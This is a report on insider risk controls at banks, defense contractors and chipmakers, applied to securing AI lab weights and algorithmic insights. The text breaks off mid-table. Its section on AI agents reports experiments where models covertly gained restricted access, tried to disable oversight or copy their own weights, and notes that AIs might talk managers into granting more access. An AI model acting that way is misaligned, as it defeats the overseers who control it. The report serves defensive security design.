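# Insider risk programs in banking, defense and semiconductors as models for AI labs

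## What each industry guards, and what an AI lab guards

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's assets, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer. An insider risk program consists of the rules, staff and systems an organization uses to prevent, detect and handle harm caused by insiders. The harm can be deliberate, as in theft or sabotage, or result from carelessness, as when a researcher tells a stranger at a conference more than she should. Banks, defense contractors and chipmakers have worked on the problem for decades, while frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, started recently.

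A frontier lab's most valuable secrets are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these insights somewhat more widely, to include cheap methods for improving a model after its main training and methods for running a finished model faster. It excludes raw data, model weights and general knowledge that is already public.

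In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Google and Microsoft had already run counter-espionage programs for years. But John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller companies he had spoken to or advised had not thought about the problem at all. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, expected AI companies to go through over the next five years what chipmakers had gone through over the previous five.

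### What happens when each asset is stolen

Money differs from the other assets because the bank no longer has it once it is stolen, and sooner or later the books fail to balance. An employee who wants to go on stealing must therefore hide the shortfall, and several of banking's best-known controls make that hard. Once the bank finds the shortfall, it can calculate the loss to the cent and can sometimes recover the money by reversing a transfer, suing or claiming on insurance. A great many employees need to handle money or the instructions that move it, and since nearly anyone can use money, the bank learns little by asking who would want it.

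A spy can photograph a classified defense document and leave the original in the safe, so no record shows anything missing. The government cannot put a figure on the damage, but it can list what the spy was able to reach and assume the worst. It cannot take the secret back, though it can sometimes make it worthless by changing a code or redesigning a system. Many people may hold clearances, but each should see only what the job requires. The main buyers are foreign intelligence services, which are patient and well funded and can appeal to ideology as well as offer bribes.

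Chip process know-how consists of the settings, materials and sequences of steps a factory uses to make working chips at a tolerable cost. Its owner, too, still has it after a theft, and so may notice only when a rival's output improves. The two sides can then argue for years over how much the rival would have worked out alone. A court can award damages or forbid the rival to use what it took, which helps if the rival does business where the court's orders are binding. Process engineers need large parts of this knowledge, and so do some of the suppliers' engineers who tune the machines. Rival manufacturers and governments that hope to build up a chip industry want it, but they also need a factory to use it. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief with a chipmaker's secrets still has to find the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are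 code, which others can put to new uses quickly.

Grotto's contrast fits weights better than insights. Someone who steals weights can immediately run the model and adapt it, without restrictions or any research of their own. In its report on securing model weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A lab could record such a sum as the replacement value of the stolen weights, but that would leave out any harm the thief does with the model. Weights are almost impossible to recover once copies spread. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

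A stolen insight can help a rival build better models, but it doesn't give the rival a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned the method before its publication could have made every later model of its own more usable. It would have needed chips, data and engineers to do so, much as someone with a stolen process recipe needs a factory. A thief without those resources can still sell the insight to someone who has them.

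The value of such knowledge can be roughly estimated. According to the same authors, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned a full year's worth of such progress could therefore reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. This figure covers the whole field, including published work, so the part that any one lab keeps secret is worth less. A lab's secrets also lose value as others make the same discoveries, sometimes within weeks.

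### How long a theft takes

Weights and insights differ in size, so different controls can protect them. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) at two bytes per parameter. If the lab lets at most 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold the weights, a thief needs at least 200 days to get the whole model out, which gives the lab that long to notice.

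That estimate is too optimistic. RAND advises assuming that a thief will copy only four bits (half a byte) of each weight, because models still perform decently in that form. This shrinks the copy to 500 gigabytes and the theft to 50 days. Part of a model, perhaps a quarter, may also be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, and it proposes far tighter limits. In one example, researchers may run any code on the server that stores the weights, but no more than about 50 accounts have an output quota, and each quota is 1 gigabyte a month.

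| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 GB a day | One researcher at 1 GB a month | Fifty researchers at 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, two bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 167 years | 40 months |
| The whole model, four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 50 days | 42 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the four-bit model | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 10 years | 2.5 months |

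The last column is the most worrying, because a quota that stops a lone researcher for decades holds for less than a year against someone who controls all fifty accounts, whether through collusion or by taking over colleagues' machines. The lab therefore also needs a cap on the total across all accounts, and people who watch for accounts that use up their quota month after month. The experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful with little disruption to work, while others thought them ineffective and a severe hindrance to research.

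Such limits do not protect insights. Some take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the 2026 study told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Others take much more space, such as a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines at 40 characters each come to only 2 megabytes. Under another of RAND's example limits, 400 kilobytes an hour, sending out that code would take five hours, while sending out the four-bit copy of the model would take about 140 years.

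Weights are also easier to defend because people can work with them without being able to read them. A researcher can send inputs to a model and study the outputs through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, so a lab can limit closer access to a few people. For the third of its five security levels, RAND proposes at most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 who may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts wanted even lower caps, with a total in the low tens. By contrast, an engineer generally has to know an insight to use it, and still knows it after leaving the office.

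### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The five levels come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" based on the resources behind them, then defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the classes and wrote a second set of requirements, for insights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
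|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
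| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" attackers of the third class. The standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most operations of the fifth class, and in 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 amount to good commercial practice, applied thoroughly. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights and is the first level to require an insider threat program. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 isolates the stored weights from outside networks. The insight levels also become stricter, but they affect employees' daily lives more. The fourth includes travel rules and screening of people leaving secure workspaces, and the fifth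 bans remote work on protected insights. Higher levels also divide knowledge more strictly among staff. A lab may reasonably choose different levels for its two assets, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as ten professional hackers with a million dollars because a robust defense against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only partly. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and skill than the hackers but already has the access they would need to gain. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, so a lab that stops there can't claim, on RAND's scale, to be protected from its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

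The grouping is weak because it describes an insider who acts alone or for a modest sponsor. An employee whom an intelligence service has recruited, or trained and placed in the lab, has both an insider's access and the backing of the fourth or fifth class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that such operatives remain hard to detect even at the fourth level, where the main defense is to limit how much any one of them can learn.

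Both reports are based on lists of attack vectors, the techniques someone could use to get at the asset. The 2024 report lists 38, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The 2026 report lists 44 and describes 38 as carried over and six as new. In the one new technical vector, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later leaks secrets when triggered. The other five exploit what people know, say or show: former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in seemingly innocent talk), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over a person's shoulder.

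Experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 2024 study, the score represented the likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protections. RAND published a rounded "center of mass" of opinion and generally assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the technique it counters. Twenty experts took part in the 2026 study, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. Their yes-or-no ratings were combined into a five-point scale and compared with the perceived strength of the defenses to find levels that were too weak or too strict. The experts thought several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for the weakest attackers, and they consistently ranked the human threats highest.

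These judgments come from small panels, so a lab can't use them to estimate how often insiders steal. Only two of the 32 people interviewed for the 2024 report were insider threat specialists, and three of the 20 in the later study had expertise in human intelligence attacks. Still, both panels regarded insiders as a major risk, though they disagreed about much else, including the value of costly physical security.

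### The assets compared

| Asset | Can the owner count the loss? | Does the owner still hold it? | Can the owner recover it? | How many people need it? | Who wants it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank money | Yes, to the cent, once someone finds the gap | No | Sometimes | Very many handle it or the instructions that move it | Almost anyone |
| Classified defense information | No; only a list of what the spy could reach | Yes | No, but changing a code or design can make it worthless | Many in total, few for each secret | Mainly foreign intelligence services |
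| Chip process know-how | Roughly and late, from a rival's progress | Yes | No, but a court may award damages or forbid its use | Process engineers and some suppliers' staff | Rival manufacturers with factories, and their governments |
| Model weights | In part, as the cost of training; harm from misuse stays open | Yes | No, once copies spread | Few need direct access; many can work through an interface | Anyone able to run the model, from criminals to states |
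| Algorithmic insights | Hardly; the value depends on the thief's resources and fades with time | Yes | No | Many researchers and engineers, who carry it in their heads | Rival labs and states with computing power, and anyone who could sell to them |

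## Dividing authority: segregation of duties and dual control

Banks expect a few employees to steal, and arrange work so that a thief would need an accomplice. Segregation of duties divides a process so that no one person can start, approve, record and check the same transaction. Dual control, also called two-party authorization in AI security documents, requires two authorized people for a sensitive action.

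The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021) defines good internal control as a state in which nobody can make a significant error or commit a significant irregularity "without timely detection". A bank fails this standard if the same person looks after an asset and keeps its records, or carries out an activity and also authorizes or reviews it.

### A wire transfer, step by step

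Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to send $40 million to a supplier. Large payments in the United States often travel over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, which accepts single payments of up to a cent less than $1 billion. Settlement there is immediate, final and irrevocable, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist for examiners at the federal deposit insurer. The bank therefore has to stop an improper payment before it goes out. The FFIEC's *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004), guidance from the joint council of US bank regulators, describes how the order moves through the wire room. Combined with the FDIC's list of duties to keep apart, the process looks like this:

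| Step | Who does it | Theft that the division blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Set access rights and limits | An administrator who can neither enter nor approve payments | Inventing a second employee to approve one's own payments |
| Authenticate the order | An employee who calls the customer back or asks for a code word | Passing off a forged instruction as the customer's |
| Enter the payment | A wire room operator, up to a dollar limit | Sending money alone: the operator can type a payment but not send it |
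| Approve it | A second employee at another terminal, who compares the entry with the order | Changing the amount or the receiving account |
| Release it | The approver, or a third employee, once the check is complete | Sending a payment that nobody has approved |
| Record it | Software that posts the payment to the accounts and numbers each message | Deleting a message, which would leave a gap in the numbers |
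| Reconcile it | Someone outside the wire room, using records from an independent source | Covering a shortfall with a false entry in the bank's own books |

The administrator in the first row handles no payments but could undo all the other divisions of duties, because someone who can create accounts can create both the operator's and the approver's. The FDIC's examiners therefore look for anyone authorized to send wires who has more than one set of credentials, and for former employees who are still on the authorized list. The FFIEC also wants independent staff to monitor the administrators.

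Standing instructions repeat a payment automatically, so an employee who changes the account number in one redirects every later payment. The FFIEC therefore expects the bank to apply its two-person check when someone first enters the instruction and to guard against unauthorized changes afterwards. At small banks, sending wires may be a part-time task for one or two people. The FFIEC accepts that these banks may be unable to separate the duties completely and suggests rotating the work and having an officer review payments.

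Dividing a task between two people doesn't always make the second person independent of the first. In an example from the Federal Reserve, one employee signs all the checks and that employee's assistant reconciles the monthly bank statements. Even if the assistant is competent and honest, examiners should treat the reconciliation as if the supervisor had done it. They can't test whether a particular assistant would stand up to the boss, so they base their judgment on the assistant's position.

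### Vaults, keys and traders

Banks apply dual control to physical assets too. A vault may have two locks, or a combination split into two halves, with a different employee in charge of each. Neither can open the door alone, and both stay until they have counted what they moved and signed for it. The bank has to store spare keys and written combinations under dual control as well, because an employee who could get the other key or half could open the vault alone. Joint custody also helps honest employees, because a colleague can vouch for each visit.

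A bank needs to control its traders' promises to pay, because a trader can commit it to a deal in seconds. Settlement staff, often called the back office, then confirm the deal with the other side, move the money and record the result in the books. A trader who also controls those steps can report a loss as a profit, or invent a trade that seems to offset a real one.

Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement for the British bank Barings' futures business in Singapore. In July 1992 he opened an account numbered 88888, where he hid his losses. They had reached about £208 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. Barings' internal auditors had warned in 1994 that he could override the controls and had recommended taking the back office away from him, but he still ran it when the bank failed. Barings' London office also sent the Singapore office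 more than £700 million without establishing which customers' trades the money was for. In its July 1995 report, the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision blamed the collapse on a serious failure of controls and confusion among managers.

Société Générale, by contrast, did separate its traders from settlement. Jérôme Kerviel, who had worked in a support department before he became a trader, got around the division by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, then cancelling or changing them before anyone needed to confirm them. He began in 2005, and by January 2008 he held positions of about €50 billion. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing them. That May, its own inspectors reported that staff had received more than 70 alerts. Staff had generally followed their procedures. They asked about an odd trade, received an explanation and closed the query without checking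 whether it was true. The bank had no procedure for monitoring cancelled trades and no limit on the gross size of a trader's positions. France's Banking Commission found serious deficiencies in the bank's internal controls and fined it €4 million.

Kweku Adoboli, who had also moved to trading from a support job, used fictitious hedges to hide unauthorized positions at UBS in London from 2008 until September 2011. The Swiss bank lost $2.3 billion. In November 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined UBS £29.7 million. The regulator found that the trading system let staff book trades with an internal counterparty without giving enough detail. It also found that support staff saw their main role as helping the traders work efficiently and didn't challenge them enough. When Adoboli's desk asked them to suspend $1.6 billion of entries in its profit and loss accounts, they agreed without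 question.

A lab is more likely to repeat the failure at UBS than the one at Barings. Few labs would formally put one researcher in charge of both the weights and the logs. But the engineers who run a lab's computing clusters are there to help researchers do their work, and they may feel they should quickly approve a request from a researcher who has a deadline and a plausible reason.

### How long ordinary bank fraud lasts

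Rogue traders are rare. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) covers more typical cases, examining 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders in US financial services. Researchers at CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, took the cases from US Secret Service files. Most victims were banks, insurers and similar firms, though some were finance departments in other kinds of organization. The study left out simple thefts from a cash drawer, and all but one of the insider cases ended in a conviction.

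The insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years, on average, before they began to steal. The employers then took almost 32 months to detect the fraud. Cummings and colleagues had these dates for only 47 of the insider cases. Managers caused average damage of $200,105 over 33 months, and other employees $112,188 over 18 months. The cases were split almost evenly between managers and others, so these two durations can't average 32 months and presumably come from a different subset. Among the non-managers, accountants did the most damage, $472,096 on average, and escaped detection for 41 months. Accountants keep the records, so their cases illustrate the Federal Reserve's rule about custody and recordkeeping.

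Most of these insiders needed little technical skill. More than half used current or past access that the employer had given them. Routine or impromptu audits uncovered 41 percent of the frauds, while software was known to have helped detect only 6 percent. Collusion occurred in 16 percent, mostly with outsiders alone. Cummings and colleagues found just one case of collusion with other insiders.

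That last figure suggests that requiring a second insider would stop many thieves, but the sample may exaggerate the benefit. Employers often decline to prosecute because the sums are small or the publicity would be bad, so the Secret Service's files don't represent all insider fraud. Two colleagues who cover for each other are also harder to catch than one. Banks try to shorten the delay with measures such as mandatory leave. A lab that relies on noticing a loss should expect to take longer than 32 months, because nothing goes missing when someone copies weights.

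### Four acts that a lab should divide

Copying a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights from one point in training, is a lab's closest equivalent to a wire transfer. The lab has to stop an improper copy before it leaves, as a bank does with an improper wire. The requester should therefore have to state the destination and the reason. An approver from another team should check both, and the storage system should block the copy unless the requester and the approver have each authorized it. Some labs have already published two-party rules for access to weights.

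The lab also needs its own form of reconciliation, in which someone who can't make copies compares the approved requests with the list of existing copies and the volume of data that has left the storage system. The list and the volume figures must come from systems that the people making copies can't edit.

Changing access rights deserves at least as much protection as copying weights. An administrator who can let one account request copies and another approve them can satisfy the two-party rule alone. The lab should have a manager request each change, an administrator with no access to weights make it, and a third person regularly compare the accounts with the list of current staff and their jobs. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, since people rarely ask to have them removed.

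Most software companies already ask a second engineer to review code changes before merging them, but the reviewer usually looks for mistakes, not theft. Training code has to read and write the weights, so a few added lines could send them elsewhere each time the program runs, without any request to copy a checkpoint. One approval of a merge covers everything the code does later, as with a bank's standing instruction. The lab should choose the reviewer, who needs to know the part of the system being changed, and should check that the code running is the version the reviewer saw.

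Finally, an insider who can disable logs can remove the evidence of the other three acts. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to disable them, such as when a log has filled a disk and stopped a training run, but they should have to ask someone in security. The logs should go to a separate system that the cluster's administrators can't alter. Numbering the entries, as Fedwire does with its messages, makes gaps visible, and someone then has to match each gap to an approved outage.

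Emergencies will make all four rules harder to follow. A cluster may fail at three in the morning when only one qualified engineer is awake. The lab can let that engineer act alone for a limited time, provided the system immediately alerts others and someone independent reviews every action the next day. This is the small bank's solution. It is weaker than dual control because the review may come after the weights have been stolen. The emergency procedure should therefore cover repairs to the cluster but not the export of checkpoints.

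### The odds of getting past an approver

Suppose an approver catches each improper request with probability *c*, independently of the others. A theft that needs *k* requests then gets through with probability (1 − *c*)^*k*. At *c* = 0.2, a theft that needs one request gets through 80 percent of the time, but one that needs ten gets through only 11 percent of the time.

| Chance of catching each improper request | One request | Ten requests | Fifty requests |
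|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 5 percent | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 20 percent | 80% | 11% | About 0.001% |

Even a mediocre approver is a strong defense against a theft that requires many approvals. One approval is enough to steal a whole checkpoint if it covers the entire file, but if each approval covers only 10 gigabytes, a thief must get 50 requests approved to take the 500-gigabyte compressed copy that RAND advises planning for.

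However, when each approval covers less, honest staff also have to make more requests, and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. If this cuts the chance of catching each step from 20 percent to 2 percent, a theft split into 50 steps goes undetected 36 percent of the time, which is worse for the lab than a ten-step theft reviewed by an attentive approver. The lab should first remove the reasons for honest requests, for example by letting researchers run their experiments where the weights already are.

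The independence assumption can overstate the protection. If 20 of a lab's 100 approvers read every request and catch any improper one, while the other 80 click "approve" without looking, an improper request sent to a random approver passes 80 percent of the time. If ten such requests all go to that same approver, the chance that all ten pass is also 80 percent, rather than the 11 percent that independence implies, because a careless approver is careless every time. A thief who can choose a careless approver always succeeds. If the system draws a new approver at random for each request, the chance that all ten pass falls back to about 11 percent.

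Improper requests also tend to look ordinary. CERT told the House Financial Services Committee that malicious insiders typically perform the same kinds of online actions as they do every day. An approver who has seen a colleague copy 30 checkpoints for good reasons has little reason to question the thirty-first. Adding a second approver helps less than the arithmetic suggests, because each may rely on the other to read the request. Even if they worked independently, two approvers who each catch 20 percent of improper requests would let 64 percent through.

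Collusion is more damaging. If there is a 5 percent chance that the approver is an accomplice, and the same person handles all ten requests, the theft gets through about 15 percent of the time at *c* = 0.2. Splitting the theft into more steps can never bring that figure below 5 percent. Choosing approvers at random helps as well, since the thief would have to recruit many of them. People who know about a theft and stay silent can also help it succeed. In an earlier study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, which Cummings and colleagues summarize, someone else knew what the insider was doing before or during the act in 85 percent of cases.

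These figures all assume that one catch ends the theft. If the approver sends the request back for a better explanation, the thief can try again and will need an average of 1.25 attempts to get each approval. Refused requests should therefore go to someone who looks for a pattern across them.

### AI agents as the second party

AI agents now write much of the code at frontier labs and review some of it, so a rule requiring two parties has to define who counts as a party. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe a human insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do harm, and argue that the description also fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Like employees, AI systems can accumulate access they no longer need. Martin and Mercer also suggest that an AI might persuade a human systems manager to expand its access by claiming it couldn't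 do its work otherwise.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about models that work inside the US government. They point to experiments in which models covertly obtained access to restricted tools, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy their own weights. Most official insider programs refer to persons or personnel, so they may not cover such models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in realistic conditions before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if both fail.

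The evidence that a deployed model would act this way is weaker. Pistillo and colleagues note that behavior in controlled adversarial tests need not carry over to real use, though they mention occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Martin and Mercer think that much apparent deceit by language models comes from ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data rather than from any intent. This matters little for the design of controls, because the Federal Reserve's examiners likewise ask what someone in an employee's position could do and conceal, regardless of whether the employee is honest.

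Pistillo and colleagues go too far, though, in calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Two agents running the same model share all their weights, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in the other, and the same hidden instruction in a file could mislead both. There is also no settled way to hold an AI accountable for what it does, as Martin and Mercer observe, whereas a human approver risks dismissal or prison.

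| Who writes and who reviews | Does it stop a dishonest researcher? | Does it stop a faulty or misaligned agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes; the researcher who started it reviews | No | Partly, if the researcher reads the change |
| An agent writes; another agent running the same model reviews, both under one researcher's control | No | Weakly, since both may have the same flaw |
| An agent writes; a different model under the security team's control reviews | Partly | Partly |
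| An agent writes; a colleague from another team reviews | Yes, if the colleague understands the change and isn't an accomplice | Yes, on the same condition |

If a researcher starts, instructs and can shut down an agent, the agent's approval should count as the researcher's own, because the agent works for the person it is checking, like an assistant who reconciles the boss's bank statements. The lab should also give each agent a separate identity and name a person responsible for it, so that an agent can't enter a request under one account and approve it under another.

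A reviewing model under the security team's control is more useful. It can check every change equally thoroughly, and might well catch more than a busy engineer. But an insider with access to the same model can privately rewrite a malicious change until it passes, then submit only that version. As a result, *c* in the calculation may be high for a careless thief and close to zero for a patient one. The model should screen changes before a person sees them, and a person outside the project should still decide on the four sensitive acts.

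The person who approves a change must be able to understand it. If agents produce more code than engineers can read, human approval becomes a formality, as the checks at Société Générale did. The lab can keep the amount of review manageable by separating the small body of code that touches weights, access rights and logs from the rest, and requiring human review of every line only for that small body.

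### Files and ideas

Dual control works when a lock or a computer can block an action until a second person approves it. It suits model weights well because they are stored in known locations and copying them requires an operation that the storage system can block.

A researcher, by contrast, can pass on an algorithmic insight from memory without requesting anything from a system, so *k* = 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1, however careful the approvers are. The lab has slightly more control if the insight is written down. Requiring two approvals to download a whole code repository would slow down a thief who wants the working details, but she could still photograph a page of notes or remember the two sentences that matter most.

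A second person's decision is more useful earlier, when someone asks to join the project. A project lead who needs more staff has an incentive to say yes, so the lab should also ask someone who doesn't depend on the project's progress whether the newcomer needs to know the method or only needs a tool that uses it.

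## Requiring absence: mandatory leave and rotation

An employee who has found a way past the approver may steal for years, so banks also take people away from their work and watch what happens without them. Mandatory leave is a required continuous absence during which the employee has no access and someone else does the job. Rotation moves employees between jobs and can have much the same effect.

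### What supervisors ask of banks

The main American text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), usually cited as SR 96-37. The Federal Reserve issued it 22 months after Barings collapsed, citing recent trading losses from illegal activities. It reasoned that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. The Federal Reserve revised the attachment in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

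A bank should first identify its sensitive posts. It should consider every employee but concentrate on those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and on anyone who can get others to do so. Trading and wire transfer need particular attention. Employees in sensitive posts should then stay away from work for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must also be long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions the absent employee normally handles.

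The bank has to cut off the employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out instructions the employee sends in. Above all, another employee must process the absent employee's daily work. Managers can grant exceptions, but the Federal Reserve expects them to document each one and tell the internal auditors why it was necessary. Smaller banks may rotate assignments continuously instead.

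The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, part of its manual for examiners, extends the two weeks to all officers and employees in its December 2004 wording (revised in 2015). If a bank's policy doesn't meet this standard, examiners should encourage its board to review and approve the actual policy and its exceptions every year, and the bank needs other controls to compensate. The FDIC also recommends rotating staff without warning.

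The NCUA, which regulates credit unions, has asked for less. In a 1996 letter quoted by the trade association NAFCU, it recommended at least one week of leave and preferably two, "not a day here and there". An earlier edition of its guide for examiners specified two consecutive weeks for sensitive posts. The current edition gives five consecutive days as an example of a useful control, according to *Consecutive Days Off & Branch Closure Obligations* from America's Credit Unions.

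All of this is supervisory guidance, not statute. The *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985) from the DFPI, California's bank regulator, says that no state law or regulation explicitly required the two weeks, but that examiners would list violations in their reports and a violation could lead to regulatory action. NAFCU adds that a credit union's insurance policy may require leave even though the law doesn't.

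Institutions use this latitude. In *Staff Paid Time Off Requirements*, Brackman describes auditing credit union staff against the employee handbook's five-day rule, although the examiners' guide named two weeks. In *Two-week vacation requirement*, an anonymous banker (True Blue, 2008) describes working at a bank that required two weeks of everyone. Another banker replied that five working days and the weekends on either side had been acceptable so far. These are anecdotes, but whether leave lasts one week or two can determine whether a fraud is discovered.

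### A theft that needs daily upkeep

Suppose a clerk collects loan installments at a branch where one customer a day pays $1,000 in cash. Each evening the bank's software lists installments more than seven days late. One Thursday the clerk pockets customer A's payment. A has a receipt and would object to a reminder, so on Friday the clerk credits customer B's payment to A's account. B's account is now short until customer C pays. Auditors call this lapping. Hiding the theft for a year takes about 250 false entries.

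The clerk then goes on leave, and a replacement credits each payment to the customer who made it.

| Day | Who pays | Where the money goes | Whose account is short that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday before the leave | A | The clerk's pocket | A's |
| Friday before the leave | B | A's account | B's |
| Monday, day 1 | C | C's account | B's |
| Tuesday to Friday, days 2 to 5 | D, E, F and G | Their own accounts | B's |
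| Monday, day 8 | H | H's account | B's, which appears on the late list |
| Tuesday, day 9 | I | I's account | B's; the replacement phones B, who has a receipt |

After a one-week leave, the clerk would return on the morning of day 8, in time to credit H's payment to B before the software printed the list of late installments. Even two weeks may be too short. If the list showed only installments more than 15 days late, B's account would first appear on the evening of day 15, hours after the clerk had returned. The bank therefore has to base the length of the leave on how long its own transactions take to clear.

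The example also shows why the Federal Reserve worries about indirect access. The clerk could phone the replacement, say that B's payment had gone to the wrong account, and ask them to use H's to correct it. If nobody did the clerk's work during the leave, the clerk would return to two weeks of payments that could cover the gap.

Kerviel's fictitious trades needed similar upkeep, but a stolen file needs none, so someone who has already copied a lab's weights can safely take leave. Leave can interrupt copying only while it is in progress, which may take weeks if the lab limits outbound data. If the copying runs under an account the lab overlooked when suspending access, it will continue during the absence, but a replacement who asks what each running program is for may find it.

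### What the fraud examiners' survey found

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest insider fraud each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median duration was 12 months.

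At organizations with mandatory leave or job rotation, the median loss from fraud was $65,000 and the median duration was 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at organizations with neither. Only 27 percent of the victim organizations had such a policy when the fraud took place. The share was 32 percent among those with at least 100 employees and 8 percent among smaller ones. Of the 18 controls in the survey, only rewards for whistleblowers were less common. Among organizations that changed their controls after the fraud, 22 percent introduced mandatory leave or rotation.

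The ACFE's comparison does not establish that leave halves losses, because it examined each control separately without holding the others constant. All 18 controls were associated with lower median losses, and a code of conduct was associated with a 50 percent reduction, slightly more than leave and rotation. A written code is unlikely to have that effect alone, and organizations that have one control probably have several others. The type of business may matter too. Frauds in banking and financial services lasted a median of 8 months, the same as frauds at organizations with leave or rotation. Bank supervisors urge the use of these policies, and if banks do use them more than other firms, part of the difference may come from something else banks do.

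The sample also includes only detected frauds, so it can't measure how many thefts mandatory leave deterred or how many remain hidden. And an organization may have a leave policy but not have applied it to the thief.

The survey also did not measure how often an absence exposed a fraud. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit and management review together uncovered another 28 percent. The survey would presumably have counted a replacement's report of a gap as a tip.

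Lapping can account for only a small share of cases. The ACFE classes it as a form of skimming, the theft of money before it reaches the books, and all skimming made up 9 percent of cases. Other schemes also need upkeep, and perpetrators tried to conceal the fraud in 89 percent of cases. But their most common method was to create a false paper document, which may need no further upkeep.

Two or more people took part in 49 percent of the frauds, a far larger share than Cummings and colleagues found in US financial services. Mandatory leave does little to expose fraud if the replacement is an accomplice, so the employee shouldn't choose who covers the work.

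Fewer than one in ten of the fraud perpetrators in the ACFE's data had refused to take vacations, but the median loss from their frauds was $250,000. A bank may reasonably ask why a clerk never takes a vacation, but a lab would learn less from asking this about a researcher, since many honest researchers skip vacations before a deadline.

### What an absence would expose in a lab

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place mandatory vacations and duty rotations at the fourth of their five levels, for staff with high privileges. They expect anomalies to surface while the regular operator is away, and they want to limit how long anyone works unsupervised. They don't specify a length. Although they list the measure as a way to protect algorithmic insights, it would do more to protect the computer systems that hold weights and run training.

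Suppose the engineer who runs a training cluster goes on leave for two weeks, and the lab suspends her accounts and login keys. A scheduled program then fails because it relied on her personal key. It may be a harmless backup she never documented, or it may copy checkpoints to an unapproved location. Her replacement has to find out which before restoring it. Most programs found this way will be harmless, but the lab will still learn which of its systems depend on one person.

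| What the employee leaves behind | Would the absence expose it? |
|---|---|
| Standing credentials, such as keys that never expire | Often, because programs that rely on them stop working once the lab suspends them |
| Private scripts | Yes, if they should run, or someone needs them, during the absence |
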